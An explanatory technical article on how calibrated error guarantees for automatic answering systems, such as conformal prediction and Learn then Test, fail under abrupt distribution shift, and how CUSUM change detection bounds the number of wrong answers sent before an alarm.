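# Calibrated error guarantees under abrupt distribution shift: the delay before detection and when to stop automatic answering

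## What does a calibrated error guarantee promise?

A calibrated error guarantee is a statistical bound on how often an automatic system gives wrong answers. The operator picks a limit, say 5%, and collects a calibration set of earlier inputs with known correct answers. A statistical procedure uses that set to decide which new inputs the system may answer, so that with high probability at most 5% of its answers are wrong. The bound holds at finite sample sizes, regardless of how the model works or how good it is, but it requires new inputs to resemble those in the calibration set.

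Many uses of language models now have guarantees of this kind. *SCOPE*, for instance, is a method for models that judge which of two answers is better. The user chooses what share of the accepted judgments may be wrong, such as 10%, and the system rejects the rest as too uncertain.

### Answering above a threshold

Suppose a support desk receives 6,250 customer messages a day. For each message, a model picks one of several dozen standard replies and gives its confidence in that reply as a score between 0 and 1. If the score passes a threshold, the system sends the reply. Otherwise it abstains, meaning it passes the message to a member of staff. At the current threshold, the system answers 5,000 messages a day, and the company has set an error limit of 5% on those answers, or 250 wrong replies a day.

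The answer rate is the share of inputs that the system answers automatically, which is 80% at this desk. The selective risk is the error rate among those answered inputs, P(wrong | answered). It excludes mistakes the model would have made on the other 1,250 messages, so even a weak model can have a low selective risk if it answers few messages. Many papers call the answer rate "coverage", which can be confusing because coverage is also the established term for the share of cases in which a prediction set (a list of candidate answers) contains the correct answer.

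The threshold has to be chosen using labelled data, because a score of 0.95 often doesn't mean a 95% chance of being right. In *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, Messoudi and Mansar (2026) tested models that output decision scores instead of text and whose makers advertise those scores as probabilities. For one of them, Jev, the average gap between score and observed frequency was 3 percentage points on a content-moderation dataset and 29 points on a dataset of scientific documents.

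### Split conformal prediction

The best-known method produces prediction sets. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes the steps, which would run as follows at the support desk.

1. The company collects n = 750 past messages that the model never saw in training and whose correct reply is known.
2. For each one it computes a score for how badly the model did: one minus the probability that the model gave to the correct reply.
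3. It sorts the 750 scores from low to high and takes the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With α = 5% that is position 714. Call its value q.
4. For a new message, the prediction set contains every reply to which the model gives a probability of at least 1 − q. If q is 0.88, every reply with 12% or more goes on the list.

The guarantee can be proved by counting. If the new message comes from the same source as the other 750, its score is equally likely to land in any of the 751 places in the combined ordering (leaving ties aside). In 714 of those places the score is at or below q and the set contains the correct reply, so the probability is 95.07%. In general, coverage lies between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). This holds even for a poor model, but its sets can be too long to use.

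The guaranteed probability is an average over both the draw of the calibration set and the new message. The long-run coverage from any one calibration set is a little above or below the target. With 1,000 calibration points and a 90% target, Angelopoulos and Bates say this coverage is typically between 88% and 92%.

A support desk cannot send a customer five candidate replies, but answering only when the set contains a single reply does not keep wrong answers at 5%. Coverage of 95% over 6,250 messages a day allows about 312 misses, and all of them could fall on the 5,000 messages that the system answers, which would make the selective risk 6.25%. In general, the selective risk is bounded by α divided by the answer rate, so a desk that answers only a fifth of its messages could have 95% coverage and still get one answer in four wrong. *Conformal LLM Routing with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*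 (Uddin and Bauer, 2026) makes this objection to an earlier system built on prediction sets, because its guarantee covered all queries together and did not bound failures among the queries it sent to the cheaper model.

### Learn then Test

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) bounds the selective risk directly. For each candidate threshold, it tests the null hypothesis that the selective risk is greater than α.

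To test one threshold, the company counts the calibration messages whose confidence passes it (n) and the wrong answers among them (k). If the true selective risk were exactly α, k would follow a binomial distribution, and the chance of seeing k or fewer errors would be

p = P(Bin(n, α) ≤ k).

A small p means that so few errors would be unlikely if the threshold's true error rate were above 5%. The procedure certifies the threshold when p is at most δ. Suppose 600 of the 750 calibration messages pass the threshold, and δ is 10%. With 22 wrong answers among the 600, p is about 0.08 and the procedure certifies the threshold, but with 23, p is about 0.11 and it does not. So the desk must observe an error rate of 3.7% or less before it can claim 5%.

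Other papers state an equivalent test using the Clopper–Pearson bound, which is the error rate u at which k or fewer errors would have probability exactly δ. The threshold passes if u is at most α.

α is the limit on the error rate, and δ is the limit on the chance, over the draw of the calibration set, that the procedure certifies a threshold whose true selective risk is above α. If many companies each drew their own calibration set and ran the procedure at δ = 10%, at most about one in ten would end up with a bad threshold. A company with a bad threshold has it every day until it recalibrates, so δ = 10% does not mean one bad day in ten. α also does not cap the number of errors on a given day. At a true rate of exactly 5%, 5,000 answers produce 250 errors, give or take about 15.

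A company will want to try many thresholds to find the one that lets it answer the most messages, but each test on the same data gives a bad threshold another chance to pass by luck. One remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides δ by the number of candidates. It is simple, but it makes every test stricter as candidates are added. Angelopoulos and colleagues avoid this with fixed-sequence testing, which orders the thresholds before anyone looks at the calibration data, normally from strictest to loosest, tests each at the full δ, and stops at the first failure. The procedure can certify a bad threshold only if the earliest bad one in the list passes its test, and the chance of that is at most δ. This reasoning depends on stopping at the first failure, so a company that keeps testing after one loses the guarantee.

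Testing thresholds from strictest to loosest is only a sensible guess at the right order, because raising the threshold does not always lower selective risk. If the model is most confident on a topic where it is wrong, a higher threshold removes correct answers and keeps the errors. The fixed-sequence guarantee still holds in that case. The simpler method of taking the lowest threshold that looks safe on the data needs a further argument, which *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) provides, with a correction for how stable the choice of threshold is. A third method is to choose the threshold on one batch of data and run a single Clopper–Pearson check on another, as *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) does for a system that checks mathematical answers with the proof assistant Lean. The check passed in 12 of 20 random splits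 of the data. This method's guarantee applies to the complete frozen pipeline, so changing any component means certifying the pipeline again.

### The smallest calibration set that can certify anything

Even a perfect record proves little if it is short. With zero errors among n answered messages, the p-value shrinks to (1 − α)^n, the chance that a system with error rate α gets n answers in a row right. Certification needs

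(1 − α)^n ≤ δ.

Take logarithms and divide by ln(1 − α). That number is negative, so the inequality turns round:

n ≥ ln(δ) / ln(1 − α).

For α = 5% and δ = 10%, the right-hand side is 44.9, so the desk needs 45 answered examples with no mistakes. For α = 10% and δ = 10%, it is 21.9, so 22 are enough. Messoudi and Mansar give the same derivation and figures.

These minimums count only answered messages, so at an answer rate of 80%, a desk needs about 56 labelled messages to get 45 answered ones. One error among the answers raises the minimum from 45 to 77, and two raise it to 105. A desk with a true error rate of 4%, which is within its limit, would get through 45 answers without an error only about one time in six. If it tested 200 thresholds under the Bonferroni correction, it would need at least 149 answers without an error.

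The experiments show what this costs in practice. Messoudi and Mansar ran 47 combinations of model and dataset at six error limits from 5% to 50%, with δ = 10% and calibration sets of 250 to about 1,050 examples. In their setting no person can take over a doubtful case, so the system falls back on the cautious action, such as blocking a message, and the limit applies to errors among the rest. The mathematics is that of selective risk. They compared Learn then Test with two shortcuts:

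| How the threshold was set | Settings with a measurable error rate | Limit exceeded on test data | Largest excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the score as a probability | 250 | 42.0% | 73 points |
| Pick what meets the limit on calibration data, with no margin | 209 | 51.7% | 9 points |
| Learn then Test | 153 | 7.8% | 3 points |

Choosing whichever threshold looks good on the calibration data fails about half the time, as expected of a method that aims at the limit with no margin. Learn then Test fails less often, but it often certifies no threshold at all. At the 5% limit, it found a usable one in only 10 of the 47 combinations. The 7.8% is not a direct check of δ, because the settings share models and datasets and each test set is a finite sample, but the gap between the methods is too wide for these limitations to explain.

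A more cautious method can also make more decisions automatically. On the moderation dataset where Jev's scores were nearly accurate, trusting them at a 15% limit let through 69% of harmless messages. Learn then Test let through 97% and stayed within the limit, at 12.8%.

### A routing system with such a guarantee

Uddin and Bauer apply the idea to model routing, where a system sends easy queries to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive one. They use Mixtral-8x7B and GPT-4, which costs about 24 times as much per query. Both models are now old, but the method does not depend on the choice of pair. A small classifier, the gate, scores how safe it is to use Mixtral from the query alone. A Clopper–Pearson bound at δ = 10% on held-out queries then sets the threshold. Sending a query to GPT-4 takes the place of abstaining.

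On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the allowed failure rate was 30%. The gate sent 36.7% of the test queries to Mixtral, with failures on 28.0% of those. A threshold tuned on validation data without a statistical margin sent 59.6% to Mixtral, and its failure rate of 31.7% exceeded the limit. On MMLU, a broad knowledge test, the limit was 20%. The gate sent 90.3% of the queries to Mixtral, with failures on 19.1% of those, and the bill fell by 87%.

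The guarantee counts a failure only when Mixtral is wrong and GPT-4 would have been right, so customers could see more than 30% wrong answers even when failures are limited to 30%. The procedure also searches upward from the lowest threshold and takes the first that passes, which is the reverse of the safe order. Uddin and Bauer defend this by showing that the failure rate fell or stayed level at over 99% of the steps on both datasets. That is decent evidence for these two datasets, but it is weaker than a proof, and the results come from a single split of the data.

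### Exchangeability, and a promise about averages

All of these constructions assume that calibration data and new data are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their joint distribution. At the support desk, this means that someone given the 750 calibration messages and today's messages in random order, with dates removed, could not statistically tell which were which. The binomial test relies on the slightly stronger condition that the data are independent draws from one fixed distribution, which implies exchangeability. *Uncertainty Quantification via Invariant-Measure Conformal Prediction* (2026) states that the coverage guarantee depends on the exchangeability of the scores and not on whether the model is correct.

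Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee applies to an average over inputs. Angelopoulos and Bates give an example with two groups that make up 90% and 10% of a population. If the prediction sets always contain the right answer for the large group and never for the small one, coverage is 90%, as promised. Similarly, if 500 of the desk's 5,000 daily answers were to refund questions, and half of those were wrong but all the others were right, the desk would give 250 wrong answers a day. Its selective risk would be 5%, so the guarantee would hold even though half the refund answers were wrong.

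No method can guarantee coverage for each individual input without assumptions about the distribution, as *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) recounts. To limit errors in particular groups, a company can name the groups in advance and calibrate on each separately, but the minimum of 45 answered examples then applies to every group. Uddin and Bauer concede that their router may fail on queries in some MMLU sub-topic more often than the overall limit allows.

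### Ways the data can change

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a system was calibrated on and the data it now receives. It breaks exchangeability, and the guarantee goes with it. Writing X for the input and Y for the correct answer, the literature distinguishes these kinds:

| Kind of shift | What changes | Example at the support desk |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The mix of inputs, P(X). The right reply to any given message stays the same. | An advertising campaign brings in business customers, who write longer and more technical messages. |
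| Label shift, or class-prior shift | How often each answer is the correct one, P(Y). Messages of each type look as they did before. | A courier strike raises "where is my parcel?" from a tenth of all messages to half. |
| Concept shift | The correct answer to the same input, P(Y given X). | The company cuts its return period from 30 days to 14, and a customer asking after three weeks now needs the opposite reply. |
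| New classes | Inputs arrive whose correct answer is not among the system's options. | The company launches a product for which no standard reply exists. |

Real events mix them. A product launch brings new classes, and it also changes who writes in and what they mostly ask about.

Shifts also differ in pace. In a gradual shift, the product range and the customers' vocabulary change over months, and each week's messages look much like the last. An abrupt shift has a change point, when the stream switches from one distribution to another, as when a new returns policy takes effect at midnight. Suppose the desk's error rate jumps from 5% to 30% at such a point. The system still answers 5,000 messages a day, but 1,500 of the replies are now wrong instead of 250. That is roughly 60 wrong replies an hour, around the clock.

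## Why does an abrupt change in the inputs void the guarantee?

One step in the proof behind split conformal prediction holds only if the new message resembles the calibration messages. An abrupt change makes that step invalid from the first message after the change point.

### The step that fails

In the first step of the counting proof, the new message's score is at or below the threshold q exactly when it is among the 714 smallest of all 751 scores, as Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) note in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*. This holds for any data because it follows from sorting alone. The next step relies on exchangeability to claim that the new score is equally likely to take each of the 751 ranks.

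Imagine someone who sees all 751 scores but doesn't know which one belongs to the new message. *Kernel-based Optimally Weighted Conformal Time-Series Prediction* (2024) gives the probability that it is a particular score v, without assuming exchangeability:

P(new score = v | all 751 scores) = (total density of the orderings with v last) / (total density of all orderings).

Under exchangeability, every ordering has the same density. Of the 751! orderings, 750! have v last, so the probability is 1/751, as the counting proof requires.

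Now suppose the calibration scores are independent draws from a density p, and the new score comes from a different density r. The probability that v is the new score is then proportional to r(v)/p(v), so scores that have become more common since the change are more likely to be the new one. If each of the 37 highest scores is eight times as likely to be the new one as any of the other 714, the probability that the list misses the correct reply is

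(37 × 8) / (37 × 8 + 714) = 29%

instead of 4.9%. The company still uses the same q, because it calculated q from old scores alone. Some methods reweight the calibration data by these density ratios, but the company would first have to know them.

Learn then Test fails in the same way. Its binomial test treats the answered calibration messages as draws from the distribution that the system will face later. After the change, finding 22 wrong answers among 600 is still good evidence that the error rate on the old messages was below 5%, but the certificate doesn't cover the new messages. If the error rate is now 30%, about 180 of the next 600 answers will be wrong.

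A void guarantee doesn't mean that errors must increase. They can also fall, for example if the new messages happen to be easy.

### How far can coverage fall?

*Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) uses total variation distance to bound how much the guarantee can weaken. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap.

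Let Z be the whole sequence of calibration points followed by the new point, and let Zⁱ be the same sequence with the new point and calibration point i swapped. If the swap makes almost no statistical difference, the ranking step is almost right. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) uses the same swap in its proof. For ordinary split conformal prediction, the result is

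coverage gap ≤ [d(Z, Z¹) + … + d(Z, Zⁿ)] / (n + 1),

where d is total variation distance and the coverage gap is the target coverage minus the actual coverage. If the data points are independent, each term is at most 2dᵢ − dᵢ², where dᵢ is the distance between the distributions of calibration point i and the new point.

After a single jump, every calibration message is at the same distance d from the new ones. A shorter argument then gives a better bound. The threshold q depends only on old messages, and the probability that a score is at or below any given q can differ by at most d between the two distributions. Coverage is therefore at least 1 − α − d. For the desk's 95% target and 750 calibration messages, the two bounds are:

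| Distance d | Lowest possible coverage, Barber and colleagues | Lowest possible coverage, single jump |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 93.0% | 94% |
| 0.05 | 85.3% | 90% |
| 0.20 | 59.0% | 75% |
| 0.40 | 31.1% | 55% |
| 0.60 | 11.1% | 35% |
| 0.80 | 0% | 15% |

These bounds are useful under slow drift. Suppose the distance from today's distribution grows evenly, from 0 for the newest calibration message to 0.04 for the oldest. The average distance is 0.02, and coverage is still at least about 91%. The desk could improve this bound by giving recent messages more weight. After a jump, that doesn't help, because no calibration message comes from the new distribution.

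For a large jump, the bound allows a wide range of outcomes. If a courier strike raises parcel questions from a tenth of all messages to half, and nothing else changes, d is 0.4 and even the better bound guarantees only 55% coverage. Yet actual coverage goes up if the model handles parcel questions well. The bound is this low because it covers the worst case, in which the full 0.4 moves from messages the model gets right to messages it gets wrong.

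Barber and colleagues also prove a tighter version that compares only the scores, so a change in features that the model ignores doesn't weaken the guarantee. But the scores depend on the correct answers, so a company can't measure this distance from unlabelled messages either.

Selective risk can rise by at most d divided by the answer rate, by a similar worst-case argument. At the desk's answer rate of 80%, a jump from 5% to 30% wrong answers requires a distance of at least 0.2. A distance of 0.01 could raise the selective risk from 5% to 6.25%, so a desk already at its limit can exceed that limit after a very small shift.

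### Why confidence does not protect the system

The threshold works only as long as high confidence goes with correct answers, and the company established that connection on old data. A model doesn't always give low confidence to unfamiliar messages, so the threshold may not send them to staff.

The change in the returns policy is the clearest counterexample. The model calculates its confidence from the message, so a customer who asks to return something after three weeks gets the same reply as last month, with the same confidence of, say, 0.97, but the reply is now wrong. The messages haven't changed, so neither the confidence scores nor the answer rate will change.

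New classes create a different problem. The model divides a total probability of 1 among the replies on its list, so one reply's share can be above the threshold even when none of them fits.

Changing only the prompt can void the guarantee, even when the questions and correct answers stay the same. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) tested such a change in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, using the model Qwen3-4B on ARC Challenge, a set of 1,172 multiple-choice school science questions. They set a confidence threshold for a 10% error limit using a standard prompt with a few worked examples, then applied it to a prompt in formal academic language and to one that asked for explicit reasoning steps.

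| Prompt | Threshold set on | Answer rate | Selective risk | Wrong answers per 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard prompt | 86.9% | 7.3% | 63 |
| Formal | Standard prompt | 90.0% | 7.8% | 70 |
| Reasoning | Standard prompt | 67.4% | 20.3% | 137 |
| Reasoning | Reasoning prompt | 36.0% | 6.7% | 24 |

With the reasoning prompt, the old threshold let through twice the permitted share of errors. Confidence fell on some questions, so the system answered fewer of them, but the number of wrong answers still more than doubled. Recalibration reduced the risk to 6.7% but nearly halved the answer rate. Per 1,000 questions, it removed about 113 wrong answers and 201 right ones.

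According to Salem and colleagues, the failure occurs because the model, given the reasoning prompt, spreads probability over several steps before it commits to an answer, which lowers its confidence even when the answer is correct. Lower confidence would make the model abstain more often, but it can't fully explain the extra errors. Either more of the accepted answers had confidence close to the threshold, or answers given with the same confidence were now wrong more often. The experiment doesn't separate these causes, and it covers only one model and one dataset.

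### How often do answering rules break their limit?

Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in the preprint *SHIFT-JEV*, compared a range of answering rules on many kinds of shift. They used Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B as decision models, which give a probability to each option on a list. They fine-tuned both on four tasks: sorting news by topic, judging the sentiment of film reviews, answering yes/no questions about a passage, and answering school science questions. They repeated the experiment with three random seeds and then tested the models in ten shifted environments:

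| Kind of shift | Test environments |
|---|---|
| New subject matter | Bank customers' requests with 77 possible intents (Banking77); financial tweets with 20 topics (Twitter-Fin); exam questions from many subjects (MMLU) |
| Label shift | News in which the most common topic is 10 times as frequent as the rarest; the same with 100 times |
| New classes | Requests with 15 listed intents and "none of the above", where half the requests fit none of the 15 |
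| Changed options | Original tasks with the options reordered; with the options reworded; with a near-duplicate wrong option added; with the correct option removed |

Saeed and colleagues report one environment separately because the correct option is missing there, which makes every answer wrong. The other nine environments, with three seeds each, make 27 tests per model and error limit. A rule fails a test if its selective risk in that test is above the limit.

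One rule answers only when a conformal prediction set contains a single option. Most of the others use Learn then Test with δ = 10%, but apply it to different scores. The simplest score is the highest probability. Another is a learned risk score, which predicts errors from the highest probability, its lead over the second, the spread of the probabilities and the number of options. The calibration data came from the four original tasks and, for some rules, from two additional tasks that stood in for future shifts. The full SHIFT-JEV rule adds further signals to the learned score. It uses the threshold from the original tasks, or a more cautious one for inputs that look unfamiliar. These are the results at a 10% limit:

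| Answering rule | Qwen3-0.6B: answer rate / average risk | Tests failed, of 27 | Qwen3-4B: answer rate / average risk | Tests failed, of 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction set with one option | 53.6% / 24.5% | 14 | 73.8% / 12.1% | 9 |
| Highest probability, all calibration data | 43.4% / 16.0% | 15 | 55.5% / 7.7% | 5 |
| Learned risk score, all calibration data | 37.9% / 6.4% | 5 | 55.8% / 4.8% | 3 |
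| Learned risk score, original tasks only | 35.4% / 5.3% | 4 | 61.2% / 6.6% | 6 |
| Risk score that includes distance from familiar data | 27.5% / 5.0% | 4 | 63.5% / 7.7% | 9 |
| Full SHIFT-JEV rule | 33.3% / 5.2% | 4 | 60.1% / 6.2% | 6 |
| SHIFT-JEV score, more cautious threshold for every input | 32.8% / 5.8% | 3 | 52.7% / 3.8% | 2 |

If the data had not shifted, δ = 10% would allow roughly 3 bad thresholds in 27. This comparison is rough because the tests share models and questions, but 15 failures are far too many. On the smaller model, the learned score reduced the failures from 15 to 5 with the same certification procedure. Saeed and colleagues suggest that a single threshold on the highest probability doesn't work across tasks with very different numbers of options, which is plausible because these tasks range from 2 to 77 options.

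The low failure counts are also largely due to abstention. Two other scores in the comparison passed every test because they answered nothing. At a 5% limit, the full SHIFT-JEV rule failed no tests because it found no usable threshold in most runs and answered almost none of the shifted inputs. The last rule in the table has the best record, but Saeed and colleagues found it when they analysed the results afterwards, so it still needs a fresh test.

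For some shifts, no confidence threshold would have been good enough. Fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B chose the correct option for only 19% of the Banking77 requests and 38% of the financial tweets. On these two tasks, even the 5% of its decisions with the highest confidence were wrong 30–60% of the time, so the desk would still be far above a 10% error limit if it answered only those messages.

The environment without a correct option shows the same weakness. The full SHIFT-JEV rule still answered about 60% of those questions with either model, and every answer was wrong. For Qwen3-4B, the share answered ranged from 28% to 86% depending on the random seed. Saeed and colleagues claim a guarantee only for kinds of data on which they have calibrated a threshold. They state that no such guarantee is possible for shifts the system has not seen, and for these they report only how often the limit failed.

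### Do guarantees survive mild shifts?

Real data are hardly ever perfectly exchangeable, yet conformal methods often work well on them. Barber and colleagues offer their bound as part of the explanation. Some shifts in the experiments also did little harm. The formal prompt raised the selective risk by half a point. In the SHIFT-JEV tests, news with very unequal topic frequencies did not reduce accuracy, although news is also easier than the original tasks are on average.

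A better test of this objection compares the same tasks in an ordinary period and a turbulent one. Lee (2026) did this in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, using eight supply-chain tasks, such as predicting the payment terms of a sales order. Lee trained gradient-boosted decision trees on records from before February 2020, calibrated prediction sets with a 90% target on records from February to July, and tested on records from after July. For a placebo comparison, Lee trained on 2018, validated on the first half of 2019, and tested on the second half.

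| What the model predicts | Loss of coverage, 2019 placebo | Loss of coverage, 2020 | Coverage in 2020, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment terms | 0.0 points | 77.1 points | 90.8% → 13.7% |
| Shipping conditions | 0.5 | 71.6 | 93.5% → 21.8% |
| Sales group | 2.0 | 71.2 | 83.6% → 12.4% |
| Shipping point | 1.5 | 18.5 | 91.2% → 72.7% |
| Delivery terms, per item | 0.6 | 11.3 | 95.0% → 83.7% |
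| Plant | 1.8 | 10.6 | 92.0% → 81.4% |
| Delivery terms, per order | 1.2 | 8.5 | 95.5% → 87.0% |
| Sales office | 0.1 | 0.1 | 99.9% → 99.9% |

The objection holds in the ordinary period, when no task lost more than 2 points, but in 2020 three of the eight lost over 70. A lack of calibration data can't explain this, since each task had at least 35,000 calibration records. The figures are averages over 50 training runs, and for some tasks the runs varied widely. The median run for the shipping point lost only 1.2 points, so a minority of very bad runs produced most of the average loss.

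The three worst models also became more confident as their coverage collapsed. Each relied heavily on a single feature. For shipping conditions and sales group, that feature was the sales document number, and hardly any of the numbers in the training data appeared in the test data. The trees still assigned each new number to some branch and gave a confident prediction. Standard statistical tests detected a shift in all eight tasks, including the one that lost 0.1 points of coverage, but their results were almost uncorrelated with the loss of coverage.

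The pandemic may not have caused the collapse. Lee calibrated on the earlier half of the February–July records and measured the "before" coverage on the later half. Coverage was therefore still close to its target some months into the pandemic and fell only afterwards, so another change in the business or its records could have been responsible. The study measures the coverage of prediction sets, so it doesn't show how many wrong answers a system that can abstain would have sent.

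Even a mild shift can push the risk above the limit when the margin is small. Salem and colleagues calibrated a threshold on equal shares of easy, medium and hard science questions, again with a 10% limit. They then tested it on a mix of 50% hard, 33% medium and 17% easy questions. This shift, a distance of about 0.17, could raise the selective risk from 7.0% to 27% in the worst case. The actual average for Qwen3-4B was 9.9%, far below the worst case and just within the limit. But the risk exceeded 10% in 47% of the 500 random splits, compared with 11% without the shift. When they defined difficulty by another model's confidence instead, the risk under the shift exceeded 10% in 31% of splits.

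Whether the desk stays within the 5% limit after a mild shift therefore depends partly on how far below 5% its true selective risk was before the shift. If that risk was 3.7%, no shift up to a distance of about 0.01 can push it above 5%. After a larger shift, the risk depends on which messages changed and how well the model handles them, and the desk can't know this until someone checks the replies.

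## How many wrong answers go out before a change can be detected?

When the desk's error rate jumps from 5% to 30%, the company can find out only by checking replies. Suppose staff check a random 2% of the 5,000 daily answers, or 100 replies a day. They find about 5 errors a day before the change and about 30 after it. The increase is easy to see after a full day, but by then about 1,500 customers have received a wrong reply. The company wants to react sooner, without stopping the system every time a few ordinary errors fall close together. Statisticians call this problem quickest change detection.

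### CUSUM

The standard detector is CUSUM (cumulative sum), which E. S. Page introduced in 1954 in *Continuous inspection schemes*. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) points out that the older Shewhart chart tests each observation alone and so ignores the evidence in earlier ones, which matters most when the change is small.

CUSUM gives each checked reply a score, the logarithm of how much more probable the result is after the change than before it:

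ℓ = ln [P(result after the change) / P(result before the change)].

At the desk, a wrong reply scores ln(0.30/0.05) = +1.79 and a right one scores ln(0.70/0.95) = −0.31. The detector adds up these scores and restarts from zero whenever the sum turns negative:

W₀ = 0, Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + ℓₙ).

The detector raises an alarm when the running sum W reaches a threshold b. About six right replies cancel one wrong reply. At the old error rate there are 19 right replies for every wrong one, so W keeps falling back to zero. Without the floor at zero, W would fall by an average of 0.20 per checked reply. At the new error rate, it rises by an average of 0.32 per checked reply.

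Without the restart, a long good period would delay the detection of a change. After 10,000 checked replies at the old rate, the sum would be near −2,000 and would need about 6,200 replies at the new rate just to return to zero.

### The lower bound on delay

Two averages describe a detector's performance. The average run length, γ, is the mean number of observations until a false alarm if nothing ever changes. The detection delay is the mean number of observations between the change and the alarm. Raising the alarm threshold increases both.

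The delay also depends on how different the two distributions are. The relevant measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average score per observation after the change. For an error rate that goes from p to q, it is

D = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln[(1 − q)/(1 − p)].

With p = 5% and q = 30%, D = 0.3 × 1.792 − 0.7 × 0.305 = 0.324. The first-order lower bound on the average delay is then

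delay ≥ ln(γ) / D.

If the company accepts one false alarm per 10,000 labelled answers, ln(γ) is 9.21 and the delay is 9.21/0.324, or about 28 labelled answers.

Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, measured delay in the worst case, over every possible change point and every possible history before it. For CUSUM, the worst history is one that leaves the sum at zero when the change comes. Lorden showed that no detector can beat the bound in the limit of rare false alarms, and that CUSUM reaches it. Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, then proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's criterion, not only in the limit. Lai (1998), in *Information bounds and quick detection of parameter changes in stochastic systems*, extended the theory far beyond independent observations and established the same bound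 for a measure of delay that doesn't assume the worst history.

"First-order" means that the formula leaves out terms that become negligible as γ grows but still matter at γ = 10,000. A threshold of 9.21 guarantees at least 10,000 labelled answers between false alarms, but by a fuller calculation for the desk, the real figure is near 100,000. Lowering the threshold to about 6.8 would bring false alarms to roughly one every 10,000 labelled answers and cut the delay to about 21, so 28 is somewhat pessimistic. It is also an average, and individual delays have a standard deviation of about 16.

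### Why no detector escapes the trade-off

The first 28 labelled answers after the change contain eight or nine errors. The old error rate can also produce such a run, but about 10,000 times less often. A run can begin at any labelled answer, so the company should expect about one like this in every 10,000 labelled answers at the old error rate. A detector that raises an alarm after the first 28 answers following the change must also raise a false alarm for this run, because the two look the same.

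In general, n answers after the change are about e^(nD) times more probable under the new distribution than under the old one. Before the change, a run of n answers therefore resembles the new distribution by chance about once every e^(nD) answers. To keep false alarms at least γ answers apart, the detector has to wait until e^(nD) reaches γ, which gives n = ln(γ)/D. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) explains the bound similarly, as the evidence required divided by the evidence per observation.

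The trade-off is at least a favourable one. The run length grows exponentially with the threshold while the delay grows only in proportion to it, as *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) sets out. At the desk, making false alarms ten times rarer costs about seven more labelled answers:

| Labelled answers between false alarms | Time between false alarms | Labelled answers before the alarm | All answers sent by then | Wrong answers among them |
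|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 days | 21 | 1,067 | 320 |
| 10,000 | 100 days | 28 | 1,422 | 427 |
| 100,000 | 2.7 years | 36 | 1,778 | 533 |

A simpler rule can do much worse than the bound. Suppose the company raises an alarm after three wrong replies in a row. At the old error rate this happens about once in 8,400 labelled answers, so false alarms are slightly more frequent than with γ = 10,000. Yet after the jump to 30%, it takes about 51 labelled answers on average to raise an alarm.

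To get below the bound, the company needs observations that carry more evidence than "right" or "wrong". *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* looks for where in a generated text a language model starts to make things up. Its detector tracks 33 measurements per token (a word or part of a word). Together they provide an estimated 3.5 units of evidence per token, about eleven times as much as one checked reply at the desk. With γ = 10,000, the bound would be under three tokens. The estimate assumes that the measurements follow independent bell curves, so it may be too optimistic.

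### From labelled answers to wrong answers

Customers receive all the answers, but staff check only 2% of them. By the time staff have labelled 28 answers, the system has sent 28.4/0.02 ≈ 1,422, of which 30%, or about 427, are wrong. This takes just under seven hours. If the labels also arrive a day late, the system sends another 5,000 answers, of which 1,500 are wrong. The total is then about 1,930 wrong answers, nearly eight times what the 5% limit allows in a day.

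The general count is

wrong answers in the undetected window = new error rate × answers per day × (detection delay + label delay),

with both delays in days. If V is the number of answers per day, c the share that staff check, n the number of labelled answers the detector needs, and L the label delay, the detection delay is n/(cV) days. The count becomes

q × V × [n/(cV) + L] = q × (n/c + V × L).

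The first term does not depend on volume. A busier desk sends wrong answers faster, but it also collects labels faster, so it sends the same number while collecting enough labels to raise the alarm. The second term grows with volume, because each label takes just as long to arrive on a busy day and more wrong answers go out during the wait.

| Share of answers checked | Label delay | Answers in the window | Wrong answers |
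|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | none | 28 | 9 |
| 10% | none | 284 | 85 |
| 2% | none | 1,422 | 427 |
| 10% | 1 day | 5,284 | 1,585 |
| 2% | 1 day | 6,422 | 1,927 |
| 2% | 10 days | 51,422 | 15,427 |

Checking five times as many replies reduces the errors by 80% when labels are immediate, but by only 18% when they take a day to arrive. Once labels take longer than about seven hours, eliminating the wait would reduce the errors more than any amount of extra checking could.

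*You Cannot Pick a Provider from the Price List* (He, Wen et al., 2026) tests this kind of detector on language-model traffic. Many companies host the same open-weight model, and their answers differ in quality. The paper's router sends queries to the cheapest host whose accuracy on a given task has passed a check, and it runs a CUSUM on right and wrong answers to detect when that host gets worse. In simulations, the delay was almost exactly proportional to 1/D (R² = 0.997). The number of queries sent to a bad host also did not grow with the length of the bad period, because the router stopped using the host after the alarm.

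The share of queries sent to a host below the required accuracy rose as fewer answers were labelled. It was 0.28% with all answers labelled, 1.26% with half, 1.47% with a fifth, and 4.57% with a twentieth. The n/c term predicts a twentyfold increase between full labelling and a twentieth, and the actual increase was about sixteenfold. The router has other safeguards that affect these figures, so they are only a rough test of the formula. No host deteriorated during a 36-hour trial with live hosts, so the detector remains untested outside simulation.

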